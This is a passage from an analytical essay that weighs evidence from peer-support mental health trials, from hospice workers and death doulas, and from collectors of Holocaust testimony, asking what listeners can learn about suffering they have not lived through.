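Puschner and colleagues call the effects of peer support on hope and empowerment in the UPSIDES trial substantial, but the figures in the online supplement suggest that they were small. On a scale from 8 to 64, hope rose 0.32 points a month faster with peer support. Over eight months that comes to about 2.6 points, which would put the average person with a peer worker ahead of about 58% of the people on the waiting list. The trial's main outcome, social inclusion, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), although people with peer support felt less isolated and more accepted.

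The participants rated their own hope, and they knew whether they had a peer worker. The people on the waiting list had nobody extra to talk to, so seven conversations with any attentive person might have raised hope as much. UPSIDES is fair evidence that peer support raises hope a little, but it can't show that the peer workers' own illnesses contributed to the effect.

Puschner and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why hope improved in UPSIDES but not in ENRICH. The ENRICH peers concentrated on connecting patients with other sources of support, whereas the UPSIDES peers put more emphasis on building a relationship and talking about their own experience. If that is the reason, ENRICH tested rather little of what is supposed to make peers different.

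Cooper and colleagues reviewed 35 earlier reviews of peer support, which covered 426 studies. Most meta-analyses of recovery, and most of hope, found a small improvement by the end of the support, usually between 0.14 and 0.31 of a standard deviation. Results for symptoms were more mixed. The best were for depression around childbirth, which fell by 0.39 of a standard deviation in a meta-analysis of 16 trials with 3,154 women.

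In their table, Cooper and colleagues describe a 14% reduction in hospital admission from one meta-analysis as significant, but its confidence interval runs from a 34% reduction to a 13% increase. Another meta-analysis found a very large reduction, but it drew on only three studies. They rated 34 of the 35 reviews as low or critically low in quality. The one high-quality review, of schizophrenia and similar illnesses, found no reliable gain in hope or recovery.

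### When the experiences don't match

A peer has lived through her own illness, which may be very unlike the client's. Someone who recovered from depression at home with a devoted family may have little idea what it is like to hear voices in a hostel. Like a nurse who has never been psychotic, she has only secondhand knowledge of psychosis. She may be worse off than the nurse if she assumes that she already understands, since people who have had a similar experience sometimes project their own feelings onto others.

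In ENRICH, patients and peer workers could easily be mismatched. The patients had psychosis, personality disorders and a range of other conditions. A coordinator chose each patient's peer worker and matched them by gender if the patient asked or the clinical team thought it best, but patients could not choose the person. Gillard and colleagues think some patients may have felt they were given the wrong peer worker. If a close match matters, that could explain the better results for depression around childbirth, because a new mother and a peer who has been one share a very specific situation. But those women differed from psychiatric inpatients in many other ways, and some were only at risk of depression.

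Defenders of peer support can reply that a peer need not claim to know what the client's illness feels like. They may share the experience of being a patient, such as living on a locked ward or finding that nobody believes them. A client who finds nothing in common with a peer should also be free to ask for someone else. Gillard and colleagues describe peer support as "an offer rather than a prescription", though their trial could not give patients that choice.

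In *Mental health peer support relationship*, Hackmann, Green and colleagues (2025) reviewed interviews and other qualitative research to find out what makes these relationships work. They conclude that the support should be accepting, personalised, empowering, available and reciprocal. A good nurse could manage most of this, but reciprocity is harder for her because a client can't easily help someone who never mentions her own troubles.

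Training can help with the problem of fit by teaching a peer to ask about the client's experience before describing her own. Peer workers in all three trials had some training. In *Experiences of peer support workers supporting individuals with substance use disorders*, a study from Egypt, one worker says that lived experience without professional training "is not enough". Others relied on supervision and meetings with other peer workers to protect their own recovery, and one feared relapsing without a mentor.

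### Can a critic work for the service?

The survivor movement raises a different objection, that services can absorb peers and silence their criticism. A peer worker who thinks her ward restrains patients too readily also depends on that ward for her wages and her next reference. *Peer-supported Open Dialogue* notes the strain of being both a person with lived experience and a member of staff. The research that Cooper and colleagues reviewed describes unclear roles, low pay and negative attitudes among other staff. These conditions would make it hard for anyone to speak up, but they don't show how often peers keep quiet. The trials also did not measure whether peers changed how a service treats its patients.

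Absorption could also help explain why peers and professionals get similar results when they do the same job. A former patient who takes on a case manager's caseload, paperwork and targets may work much like any other case manager. The extra time peers spent with clients suggests they had not been fully absorbed.

People who want to keep peer work inside services usually answer that services should run it better, with clear job descriptions, supervisors who are experienced peers themselves, and colleagues who understand what peers are for. *Implementing peer support into practice in mental health services* suggests that poor implementation may be one reason many ENRICH patients had so little contact with their peer workers. That may be true, but the same excuse could be used to dismiss any disappointing trial of peer support. ENRICH had experienced peer workers as coordinators, and Gillard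 and colleagues report that recruitment, training and supervision all went as planned.

Another reply is that researchers have judged peers by the service's goals. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, studies often concentrate on clinical outcomes when hope, empowerment and social inclusion would suit peer support better. This criticism is reasonable, but readmission still matters because patients want to stay out of hospital too.

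People with lived experience could help decide which outcomes matter, but researchers have seldom asked them. Only one of the 35 reviews in Cooper's survey reported involving them. Cooper and colleagues involved them at every stage from the protocol to the final draft, and still found the evidence on effectiveness mixed.

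## What do hospice workers and death doulas learn from the dying?

Nobody who helps dying people has been through the whole of dying, so hospices have no equivalent of the peer support worker who has recovered from a client's illness. Hospice staff have to learn by watching and listening. The best example of how much this can teach them is *total pain*, a concept Cicely Saunders developed from conversations with patients at St Joseph's Hospice in London. Saunders had been a nurse and a social worker before she became a doctor.

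David Clark recounts one of these conversations in End of Life Studies' *Total pain* (2014). Saunders asked a Mrs Hinson about her pain, and she said it had begun in her back, "but now it seems that all of me is wrong". Her husband and son would have lost wages if they had stayed at home with her, she said, and she could have cried for her pills and injections but knew she shouldn't. Nobody had seemed to understand, and it was wonderful now to begin to feel safe again. Saunders noticed that a question about pain had brought out physical, mental, social and spiritual troubles. She published the answer in 1964, and in another paper that year she defined total pain as including physical symptoms, mental distress, and social and emotional problems.

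Mrs Hinson's remark about the pills and injections pointed to a problem that doctors could fix. They had learned to space out doses of strong painkillers as widely as possible, for fear of causing dependence, so patients often had to wait in pain for the next one. Saunders gave the drugs regularly, before the pain came back. Patients could tell her that waiting was miserable, but it took research to show that regular doses were safe. At St Christopher's, the hospice she founded in 1967, Robert Twycross found that dying patients' doses did not keep rising and sometimes fell.

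Of 3,362 patients at St Christopher's between 1972 and 1977, more than three quarters had pain problems when they arrived, and only 1% continued to have them. These are the hospice's own figures, and Saunders had a reason to want the second one low, because she thought relieving pain was the most important part of the answer to calls for euthanasia. If staff judged whether the pain had gone, they may have missed some, since even hospice doctors can mistake severe pain for moderate pain. But even if the true figure were 10%, most of the patients who arrived in pain would still have got relief.

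Saunders got the idea of total pain partly from patients, but *Extending the concept of total pain to cancer survivorship* also traces it to her religious convictions and her reading. Rattner (2023), in *‘Total pain’*, questions the belief that patients' mental reactions to approaching death contribute greatly to their suffering. She sees in it the influence of Saunders's Christianity and of Viktor Frankl, a concentration camp survivor who wrote about the search for meaning. Saunders once wrote that "a cry just to be rid of pain is not worthy of man", which many people in pain would dispute. She also took Mrs Hinson's wish to feel safe as a spiritual need, though Mrs Hinson may have felt safe simply because her injections had started to arrive on time. Such interpretations still matter because the concept remains palliative care's implicit theory of suffering and shapes its guidelines and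 questionnaires, as *The dual structure of ‘total pain’* (2026) argues.

### What the workers say they have learned

Kathryn Mannix, a former palliative care doctor, thinks the public has forgotten what ordinary dying looks like. In Downe's short animated film *Dying for Beginners* (2023), which she wrote and narrated, Mannix explains that dying has recognisable phases that are much the same for everyone. People grow weary, eat less and sleep more, then become unconscious for longer and longer periods. Their breathing alternates between deep and shallow, and between fast and slow, until it gently stops. Mannix has also noticed that dying people often think less about themselves and more about others, and that they leave the same last messages: sorry, I forgive you, thank you, I love you.

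Bronnie Ware, an Australian who looked after dying people in their homes, became famous for a list of their regrets. In AARP's *5 Top Regrets of the Dying*, she writes that her patients wished they had lived a life true to themselves, worked less hard, expressed their feelings, kept in touch with friends and let themselves be happier. She adds that every one of them found peace before dying.

*Death doulas* give dying people and their families non-medical support. They are named after birth doulas, who support women in labour. A doula may sit with someone through the last hours, explain what is likely to happen, help record a life story, or speak up for the patient to doctors and relatives. *Describing the end-of-life doula role and practices of care* (Krawczyk and Rush, 2020) gives the first detailed classification of these services, based on interviews with 22 experts in four countries.

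Doulas learn the work from private training organisations, and some come to it from medical jobs. Nursing students in Singapore took a two-day doula course. Rawlings, Miller-Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Death doula working practices and models of care*, note that doulas work without governing oversight. *Death doulas*, a scoping review, lists inconsistent training and the lack of a regulator among the movement's obstacles. Some doulas want regulation to protect vulnerable clients. Others call what they do "heart work" and think rules would spoil it.

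Hospice workers and death doulas both describe patterns that anyone at the bedside could observe, report what patients said, and tell healthy people how to live.

| Who | Observable pattern | What patients said | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mannix | Sleep gives way to unconsciousness, and breathing slows and stops | Sorry, I forgive you, thank you, I love you | Talk about death sooner |
| Ware | Patients grow and change in their last weeks | "I wish I didn't work so hard" | Choose happiness |
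| Doulas | Families are calmer when they know what to expect | Loneliness distresses them more than death does | Dying people should shape their own deaths |

### Is dying usually gentle?

Other clinicians can check the physical part of Mannix's account. The Royal Marsden Manual's *End of life care* lists much the same changes, though it adds that a few patients stay awake until minutes before they die.

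What the dying person feels is harder to establish. The film says that rattling breath is not uncomfortable and that hearing is the last sense to go. *What does dying feel like?*, Mannix's article for a science magazine, is more careful. She writes that people breathe noisily "without apparent distress" and that the brain responds to sounds even close to death, but that nobody knows how much sense voices make to the person. She adds that researchers have no proven way to investigate what people experience while dying. Her years at the bedside support these more careful claims. The film is meant to reassure families, who may not notice when it moves from what staff can see to what the patient feels.

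Some deaths are also much harder than the one in the film. For *‘Beyond the Reach of Palliative Care’* (2024), Pollock, Caswell and colleagues interviewed 34 bereaved relatives and 12 terminally ill patients in Britain and held discussions with members of the public. Some described calm deaths, but others had watched suffering that no care seemed to relieve. Pollock and colleagues argue that the hospice ideal of a good death still fits cancer best, while many old people die after a long decline from several illnesses. Most of the relatives and members of the public volunteered after seeing a notice, so the study can't show how common bad deaths are. But a palliative doctor's experience is selective too, because she mostly sees people receiving palliative care.

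### What did the patients really say?

Ware spent far longer with each patient than most professionals do. In a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, posted as the article's author, she said she was with people for twelve hours a day, at least five days a week, for their last three to twelve weeks. She thought this was why they wanted to tell her their regrets, but said the subject did not come up with every patient. Yet she wrote in the article that every male patient regretted working so hard, which can be true only if all the patients who never mentioned regrets were women.

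Ware published no counts, and Silicon Canals reports that she has said her list is definitely not academic research. The same article describes a 2005 analysis of eleven studies of regret, in which people's regrets were most often about education, then career. The analysis doesn't support Ware's list, because a regret about one's career may be a wish to have worked harder and the people in the studies weren't dying, but it doesn't refute the list either. Her list is good evidence that some dying people say these things to a carer they know well, but poor evidence of how many do.

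Dreams and visions are a better-studied example. Hospice staff have long described patients who see dead relatives shortly before they die, and in a 2013 survey of hospice nurses cited by Scientific American, 89% associated these experiences with calm and peaceful deaths. To hear from the patients themselves, Christopher Kerr, who runs a hospice in Buffalo, New York, worked with Donnelly and other colleagues on *End-of-life dreams and visions* (2014), repeatedly interviewing 59 people in a hospice unit. Most had at least one dream or vision, and nearly all of those who did said it felt real. Dreams of the dead comforted patients more than dreams of the living, and became more common as death approached.

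The patients' reports only partly support the nurses. According to The ASCO Post's *How End-of-Life Dreams and Visions Are Bringing Comfort to Dying Patients*, about 60% of the patients found their dreams comforting and nearly 19% found them distressing. A companion study, *End-of-Life Dreams and Visions* (Kerr, Woodworth and colleagues, 2015), also found distressing experiences and unfinished business among the themes that 63 patients described.

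Many dreams were also more ordinary than the stories that staff tell. *Expanding the Understanding of Content of End-of-Life Dreams and Visions* (Depner, Grant and colleagues, 2020) draws on 548 dreams collected from 55 people receiving hospice care at home. Some patients dreamed of dead parents, but others dreamed of people from television commercials, a bicycle going too fast down a mountain, or a dog that smiled and urinated on the bed. Staff are probably more likely to retell the dreams about dead parents.

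The way clinicians classify visions may make the visions seem more comforting than they are. A table by Depner and colleagues for telling visions apart from delirium, a state of confusion common near death, describes people with delirium as distressed and people having visions as calm. The researchers used a separate test to exclude delirious patients, so the table did not bias their results. But a nurse who relied on it might mistake a frightening vision for delirium and remember only the peaceful ones.

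### Dying as people imagine it

Kerr's patients were answering hospice researchers' questions, whereas Goranson and colleagues (2017), in *Dying Is Unexpectedly Positive*, studied writing that people had produced for other reasons. They found 25 blogs by people who wrote until they died of cancer or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. They compared 597 posts from the last three months of life with posts by 45 people who imagined having terminal cancer. They also compared the last words of 396 prisoners executed in Texas with statements by 117 people who imagined facing execution. In both comparisons, they used a computer program to count words expressing positive and negative emotions.

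| Writing | Positive words | Negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' blogs | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| Imagined blogs | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Prisoners' last words | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Imagined last words | 6.4% | 7.0% |

The patients' writing had fewer negative words than the imagined writing, but no more positive ones. Human raters mostly found the real writing less bleak too, though their results varied. Trained raters found the blogs less negative but no more positive. They rated the last words as more positive, with no difference in negativity. Across both studies and all the methods, the real texts were less negative by 0.48 of a standard deviation, so the average imagined text would be more negative than about 68% of the real ones.

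Part of the gap probably comes from the task. A person asked to write one post about having months to live will write about dying, while a patient who has already posted dozens of times may write about her grandchildren. The gap is still a useful reminder to outsiders that a dying person's life contains other things. The bloggers also liked to write and were well enough to do it, and both they and the prisoners may have wanted to comfort their audience.

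Goranson and colleagues also asked 151 people to sort real last statements from imagined ones, and the judges couldn't tell them apart. The imagined statements were convincing even though they were too grim on average. The judges had never been on death row, so this was not a proper imitation game, but it shows that an account's plausibility to outsiders is weak evidence of its accuracy.

None of the people who imagined dying were chosen for their experience with dying patients. If hospice nurses wrote the imagined posts, researchers could find out whether years of caring for dying patients had given them a more accurate idea of what dying is like.

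### Does the work change the workers?

Ware's advice to choose happiness goes beyond what her patients could have shown her, because they could tell her that they regretted their choices but could not know whether different ones would have made them happier. She also writes that many patients became ill because of bitterness they had carried, but she could not have learned the cause of their illnesses by sitting with them. Mannix's advice has somewhat better support. She has met many bereaved people who wished they had talked about dying and nobody who regretted doing so. But some of the patients Pollock and colleagues interviewed did not want more information, and other participants hoped to drop dead without warning, even though they knew it would be terrible for their families.

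If these lessons are sound, we might expect the people who hear them most often to live differently or fear death less, but there is little evidence on this. *Exploring and understanding different perspectives* (Wexler and Walshe, 2025) reviewed 33 papers on death doulas and people who do similar work. In the one randomised trial, 16 nursing students in Singapore trained and served as doulas while 17 others did not, and the doulas' attitudes to death improved. With so few students, the result is only suggestive, and it does not show how twenty years of the work would affect someone. In another study, 74 American doulas reported little burnout and much satisfaction from helping others, but people who were miserable doing the work had probably already left.

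Many doulas took up the work after someone close to them died, so some of what they believe about death may have come from that loss rather than from clients. Most of the papers give the doulas' own view, and only four included dying people, so there is little evidence to check what doulas say about their clients feeling seen and heard.

### What the dying can't or don't tell them

Hospice workers hear least from patients who are close to death, the stage they most want to understand. Half of the interviews in Kerr's 2014 study took place more than 15 days before death, and the researchers excluded anyone too confused to take part. Kerr told The ASCO Post that he doesn't think anyone can know how a person in a coma experiences death.

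Patients who can speak may hold things back. In a discussion held by Pollock and colleagues, a man said, based on what he had seen with his wife, that dying people worry constantly about being a burden and usually don't tell anyone. A patient who depends on one carer for twelve hours a day also has a reason to say what the carer would like to hear. Spending weeks with a patient helps, because it is hard to keep up a brave face for that long, but it may also make the patient more anxious to spare the carer's feelings.

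Hospice workers know that they too will die, while most other professionals who hear about suffering may never go through it themselves, as an oncologist may never have cancer. This gives hospice workers a personal reason to listen closely, and also to believe that everyone finds peace in the end. One doula told researchers that death was "like a colleague with another company" and that she didn't know what this colleague did. When she is dying, she can compare what she told her clients with what she finds, as doctors who fell ill have done, but only while she can speak.

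## What do recorders of Holocaust testimony say cannot be passed on?

People who record Holocaust testimony cannot hear from most of those they would want to, because the Nazis murdered them. David Boder, a Chicago psychology professor who made the earliest known recordings of survivors, acknowledged this in the title of his 1949 book, *I Did Not Interview the Dead*.

In 1946 Boder toured refugee camps in France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany with a machine that recorded sound on steel wire. EHRI's *Voices of the Holocaust* reports that he brought home over 90 hours of testimony, and Illinois Tech Magazine puts the number of speakers at 130. Few people heard any of it. Boder's book contained eight interviews and he later published 70 transcripts, but almost fifty interviews were still untranscribed when he died in 1961. Voices of the Holocaust's *The Voices Project* says a team at his old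 university finished the work in 2009.

Survivors in the United States also had few listeners. When the psychologist Henry Greenspan began interviewing them in the 1970s, he found that most had only really talked about the war with each other, according to the introduction to a conversation between Greenspan and Headrick (2018).

### Two ways to interview a survivor

The Associated Press (2018) reports that a community project in New Haven, Connecticut, began filming survivors in 1979 and gave 183 testimonies to Yale University two years later. The collection became Yale's Fortunoff Video Archive, whose interviewers let the witness lead. They ask questions mainly to clarify what the witness has said, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

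The film director Steven Spielberg founded what is now the USC Shoah Foundation in 1994, after making *Schindler's List*, and aimed for 50,000 interviews. The foundation's *Collecting Testimonies* says that it trained 2,300 candidates as interviewers in 24 countries. An interviewer visited the survivor a week beforehand to fill in a questionnaire, then asked on camera about life before, during and after the persecution. At the end, survivors could show photographs and introduce their families.

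The sizes of the two newer collections come from the University of Notre Dame library's *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies* and the USC Shoah Foundation's *Visual History Archive*. The USC total includes survivors of other genocides.

| Collection | Recorded | Size | Length of an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boder | 1946 | 130 people | About 40 minutes on average |
| Fortunoff, Yale | From 1979 | More than 4,400 testimonies | 30 minutes to over 40 hours |
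| USC Shoah Foundation | Mostly 1994 to 1999 | 60,394 testimonies | Over two hours on average |

An interview's format can affect the kind of story a survivor tells. An interview that finishes with the grandchildren tends to look like a story of recovery, whatever the survivor said in the first hour. The French historian Annette Wieviorka complained that Spielberg's project was meant to show ordinary people who had returned to normal, whereas the founders of Yale's testimony archive stressed survivors' sense of having lived on another planet.

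Shenker (2015), in *Reframing Holocaust Testimony*, finds that contrast too simple. He studied both archives and the collection at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, and found that each had its own standards for judging testimonies. Some valued a coherent story or dramatic effect, and witnesses often resisted what the interviewers wanted. He also found at least 14 people who had testified at all three. Each person's account varied with the interviewer, but the interviews took place years apart, so age and practice may explain some of the differences.

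### Can a mistaken account be worth having?

Oral historians don't expect people to remember every fact correctly. Portelli (1979) argued in *What Makes Oral History Different?* that subjectivity and memory, which make other historians distrust spoken accounts, are among the strengths of oral history. His best-known example is Luigi Trastulli, an Italian steelworker whom police shot dead in 1949 during a protest against NATO. According to History Matters, people who talked about the death routinely got the date, place and reason wrong. Many moved it to 1953, when the steelworks laid off thousands of people and workers fought the police in the streets. In their version he died in a battle over jobs, which made his death seem less senseless.

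Portelli concluded that "errors, inventions, and myths lead us through and beyond facts to their meanings", as quoted in Indiana University's *The Available Past as Oral History*. But he could learn this from the error only because he knew the real date. Without the newspapers and police records, a historian might have taken 1953 as a fact. Portelli accepted that some accounts are false. In a passage that appears in University of Texas School of Information's *Diverse Personnel in Libraries*, he wrote that an infinity of possible truths does not do away with manipulation and error.

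Historians of the Holocaust often have no documents to check testimony against. Christopher Browning, who reconstructed life in a group of Polish labour camps mainly from survivors' accounts, compares many witnesses and takes their conflicts seriously. Shenker explains that Browning treats them as separate people who often disagree, and does not merge their accounts into one collective memory.

The interviewer also helps make the account. The American historian Michael Frisch expressed this in the title of his 1990 book, *A Shared Authority*. A historian chooses the questions and edits the answers, but the speaker lived through the events and has already interpreted them, so both are authors. Frisch was describing any interview, even one in which the historian believes he is in charge.

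Authority can shift within a conversation. In oral-history.ir's *A Dialogical Relationship*, a young researcher mentions to an old woman who lives alone, while the recorder is off, that she too has had surgery for breast cancer. "So you're one of us", the woman says, and then tells the researcher she is only a child. They end up comparing scars. Their shared illness made the researcher an insider, but the older woman still had more to teach her.

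### Langer's limit

Lawrence Langer, a literary scholar who watched hundreds of Yale's tapes and trained interviewers, thought survivors could never convey some of what they know to a listener. He based this on a distinction he took from Charlotte Delbo, a member of the French resistance who survived Auschwitz. *Common memory* is the story a survivor tells from the safety of the present, with dates and events in order. *Deep memory* is the ordeal itself, which can break into the story and stop it.

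Delbo's own example was thirst. After the war she could say she was thirsty and ask for a cup of tea, using the word as everyone else does. But when she dreamed of the thirst she had suffered at Birkenau, the main killing site at Auschwitz, she felt it again in her body and was half mad with it. A listener who hears "thirst" will naturally think of her own. In Cath's terms, this gives the listener silver-grade knowledge at best, and Delbo's dream suggests that the listener's thirst may be only slightly like Delbo's.

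Interviewers can get in the way of deep memory. Shenker describes some who try to keep witnesses to chronological order, but a witness may start reliving the past and be unable to go on. Others try to extract deep memory straight away, before the witness has built the story it would interrupt.

Langer's other well-known term is *choiceless choice*, a decision between terrible options that the victim did not create. *Lawrence Langer on Yale's Video Archives of Holocaust Testimonies* (Langer, 1996) mentions women who gave up their newborn babies to save their own lives, and people who looked for safer work knowing that someone else might die as a result. Praising or blaming these people assumes a freedom they didn't have. One witness in the archive said that in Auschwitz "you didn't do; it was done to you".

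For the same reason, Langer refused to treat survival as a triumph. Attributing survival to unusual endurance implies that the dead lacked it, but typhus and selection for the gas chamber were not tests of character. Witnesses seldom described their survival as a triumph. They knew that their luck could not be separated from another person's misfortune.

In a later essay on Langer, Shenker says that only survivors can fully comprehend what they went through, but that interviewers and audiences must still try, while admitting that they will fail. This is reasonable if the attempt can partly succeed, and Langer's own career shows that it can. He learned from the tapes that many people survived because they had a relative to look after, which contradicted a scholar who thought survivors had been free of family worries. He also found more candour than he had expected. Langer knew a great deal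 secondhand about how people had lived and died in the camps, so the limit he describes applies to what the experience was like.

Langer may have listened selectively. Shenker objects that he attends to shattered moments at the expense of coherent or affirming ones, which is also a preference about how testimony should sound. A woman who says she went on to have a happy marriage may be avoiding something, but her account may also be accurate.

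### Levi's missing witnesses

Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, thought that survivors did not know the worst of it, because they had usually had some luck or privilege, such as his own job in a laboratory. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) he wrote that the complete witnesses were the people who died in the gas chambers and those who starved until they no longer responded to anything, hardly any of whom came back. Levi thought they could not have testified even with pen and paper, because they had lost the ability to observe and describe long before they died.

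If Levi is right, even survivors know the worst of the camps only secondhand, and speak about it on behalf of people they watched. But a few prisoners recovered from the last stages of starvation, and in 1987 two Polish doctors, Zdzisław Ryn and Stanisław Kłodziński, published some of these survivors' recollections. Levi's claim therefore holds without exception only for the dead. A better interviewer might narrow the gap between survivor and listener that troubled Langer, but could not recover what the dead knew.

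### Partners in conversation

Greenspan also thinks that survivors cannot simply retell the Holocaust as a story with a beginning, middle and end, but he attributes part of the difficulty to how people listen. Woolf (1999), in *Engaged Dialogue with Holocaust Survivors*, a review of his book, explains that in a first interview survivors often say what they think the listener expects to hear. Repeated images, silences and contradictions begin to form a pattern only over many conversations. One man kept his small shop in a poor district of an American city, and when he talked about that ghetto he was partly talking about the wartime one. An interviewer who asked only about the war years would have missed the connection.

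Greenspan's remedy is to interview the same survivors repeatedly. *On listening to Holocaust survivors* (Greenspan, 2010) draws on thirty years of interviews with one core group. His meetings with survivors have continued for months, years and in a few cases decades, according to the Center for Judaic, Holocaust, and Peace Studies' *Hank Greenspan Lecture* (2020). This gives survivors many chances to correct him, as Charon's patients could correct what she wrote, but he can know only a few people well this way. The second half of his 1998 book is about seven survivors. People willing to talk to a psychologist for decades may be unlike those who gave one interview or none. It is also hard to tell whether a later account is truer than the first or has changed to suit the friendship.

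Greenspan describes his work as an answer to Ruth Klüger, who survived Auschwitz as a child and became a professor of German literature. Klüger complained that when people did listen to her, they adopted a special pose and did not listen "as partners in a conversation". In her memoir she recalls a discussion of claustrophobia in which other people described their experiences of confinement. She had been packed into a freight car bound for Auschwitz, but she kept quiet because mentioning it would have ended the conversation. Klüger thought people can understand one another only by comparing experiences, so a listener who reverently declares the camps beyond comparison leaves the survivor with nobody to talk to.

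Inga Clendinnen, an Australian historian who had written about human sacrifice among the Aztecs, objected to calling the Holocaust incomprehensible. In *Reading the Holocaust* (1998), she argued that historians can partly understand even very alien people, including the SS, by patiently working out what they did and what they thought they were doing. Much of her book is about how perpetrators could act as they did, whereas Langer mostly asks how victims felt, so a reader could accept much of both. But her objection also applies to people who listen to testimony. Thomas Trezise, a professor of French at Princeton, similarly suggests in *Witnessing Witnessing* that calling the Holocaust unspeakable can stand in for a refusal to listen.

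### Four chimneys

Trezise's main example is a story told by Dori Laub, a psychiatrist and child survivor of the Holocaust who helped found the Yale archive and conducted interviews for it. In a 1992 essay, Laub describes a woman in her late sixties who spoke about Auschwitz almost in a whisper until she came to the prisoners' revolt. She suddenly became animated and said she had seen four chimneys go up in flames and explode, and people running. Then her voice went flat again. In the revolt, in October 1944, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria attacked their guards and destroyed one crematorium, not four.

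Laub writes that historians at a conference later watched her tape and rejected her whole account because of this mistake. They feared that Holocaust deniers would use any error to discredit everything else. He replied that one exploding chimney was as incredible as four, and that she was testifying to something more important than the number, which was that Jews had rebelled where such a thing did not happen.

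The story became a favourite example of how a sensitive listener can hear what a pedant will miss. But when Trezise compared it with the recordings, he concluded that the woman was arguably a composite of at least three survivors, with some features exaggerated or largely invented. (The Fortunoff Video Archive lists three testimonies that his book cites, by Irene W., Rose A. and Serena N.) Laub also describes battle cries, screams and a stampede of people breaking loose as if anyone in the room would have heard them in her words, but he imagined most of this.

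Trezise suspects that Laub made the historians seem more foolish than they were, since Laub's is the only record of their remarks that Trezise discusses. According to Laub, one historian said that the woman had no idea what was going on, and pointed out that the SS crushed the revolt and that the Polish resistance had betrayed the Jewish underground. But Trezise found that she had said the men knew this would probably be the end for them, that the SS killed them all, and that possible help from outside never came. Historians also have ordinary ways of dealing with a wrong number, such as comparing witnesses, so they had no need to reject the rest of her testimony.

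In *On Holocaust Testimony and Its "Reception" within Its Own Frame*, Laub (2009) answered an earlier version of this criticism by arguing that researchers' personal investment in the material produces important data, as long as they carefully monitor their own emotional reactions, as psychoanalysts learn to do. That may be a good method, but readers of the original essay could not tell the woman's testimony from Laub's reaction to it.

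Portelli might say that Laub's version, like the stories about Trastulli, contains errors that show what the revolt meant to the teller. This is a fair reading of Laub as a survivor, but he has less excuse as a scholar because he could have replayed the tape before publishing.

Laub had lived experience, psychiatric training and long practice as a listener, and the historians knew more about the revolt than the witness did. Yet he added things to her account, they apparently missed things in it, and both errors fit what they already believed. One case can't show how often this happens, but it does show why recordings are valuable, because an outsider could catch both mistakes only by going back to the recording. Most conversations between doctors and patients are not recorded.

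When Laub later replayed tapes of his interviews with survivors who had spent decades in Israeli psychiatric hospitals, he found a great many unconscious reactions by the interviewers to the patients. Pinchevski (2017) describes the interviews in *Counter-Testimony, Counter-Archive*. One survivor, Rafy Rakovsky, had hidden in a monastery as a boy and later worked as an actor. He rarely said more than a couple of sentences, and whenever Laub asked how he had felt, he answered "equanimity". Laub did not know of a colleague's story that Rakovsky had broken down just before he was to play a pope accused of ignoring the Holocaust. The story is unreliable, since it ends with a suicide that never happened, but it might have suggested a question. Laub had written that "it might be useful, sometimes, not to know too much", because a listener who knows what to expect may stop hearing.

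### Machines in the archive

Soon no survivors will be left to interview. The USC Shoah Foundation has prepared for this with *Dimensions in Testimony*, for which survivors answered hundreds of questions on film. A museum visitor asks a question aloud, and software selects a recorded answer. Burzlaff (2025), in *Listening after the end*, points out that the program matches keywords and doesn't understand the question. The most conflicted answers may never be played, because nobody thinks to ask for them or the software fails to find a match. The survivor also can't ask anything back, so the visitor is hardly the conversation partner Klüger wanted.

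With this system, the visitor does at least hear only the survivor's own words. Burzlaff also tried a chatbot that plays Anne Frank and found its answers plausible but often fabricated. The website invites people to ask about her death. Her diary stops three days before her arrest, so she left no testimony about her death, and anything the chatbot says about it in her voice is invented.

Todd Presner, who studies digital culture and the Holocaust at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses computers to analyze the recordings. In *The Ethics of the Algorithm*, Presner (2014) starts from the belief that viewers of a testimony have a duty to listen, because genocide victims remain isolated if nobody hears them. Yet nobody can listen to all the testimonies. At two hours per testimony, one person working forty-hour weeks would need 58 years to watch the USC collection. The Fortunoff Video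 Archive is much smaller, but its director, Stephen Naron, says people have viewed only a fraction of its testimonies.

Presner's team uses a program to break sentences into subject, verb and object. In "We had to wear the yellow star", for example, "we" is the subject, but "had to" shows that someone forced them. By collecting such fragments from thousands of interviews, the researchers can compare how survivors describe acting and being acted upon. In principle, this could test Langer's claim, based on the hundreds of tapes he had watched, that survivors were not decision-makers.

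Grammar may be a poor guide to whether a witness had a real choice. If a woman says "I gave them my baby", a program that looks only at the form of the sentence will identify her as a person who acted, while Langer would see a choiceless choice. Someone has to read the surrounding testimony to tell the difference. Shenker worries more broadly that an archive built for searching encourages people to look for clips that illustrate a point instead of watching whole interviews. Presner shares some of this worry. Burzlaff explains that Presner criticises standard keywords for leaving out silences, stammering and changes of tone, and has tried to record some of these by measuring pitch, pauses and breath. A researcher can use the measurements to find where a witness fell silent and listen to that part.

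The method's most ambitious use concerns Mala Zimetbaum, who could not testify. She was a Jewish prisoner at Auschwitz who used her post as an interpreter and messenger to help others. She escaped in 1944, but the Germans caught her and she died in the camp. Presner's team collected more than two thousand fragments about her from other survivors' interviews and arranged them by themes such as solidarity, escape and death. A human listener would probably not have put together so many passing remarks. But survivors disagree about how she died, and some were repeating what they had heard from others, so a historian still has to find out which of them were there.

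## Does long acquaintance with others' suffering improve moral judgement?

Clinicians decide every day what should happen to their patients, and legislators ask them what the law should allow. Oral historians seldom have to make such decisions about the people they interview. A clinician can know a hardship well and still misjudge what to do about it. But many moral mistakes rest on factual ones, which is the best reason to give experienced clinicians some moral authority. Theresa Brown knew what food does to a dying body, so she could correct the wife who thought her husband would starve. Someone who has seen hundreds of deaths should make fewer mistakes of this kind. She may also notice what a newcomer would miss, such as a patient who agrees to everything only while his daughter is in the room.

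Long experience can also distort judgement. Clinicians see only the people who come to them, have a profession to defend, and get used to things that ought to trouble them. The doctors who made dying patients wait in pain for their next dose, for example, had seen far more of that pain than the public had.

### Who opposes assisted dying?

Assisted dying is a good test of both arguments, because doctors who specialise in care of the dying oppose it much more often than other doctors do. In assisted dying, a doctor either prescribes lethal drugs for the patient to take (physician-assisted suicide) or administers them (euthanasia), at the patient's request.

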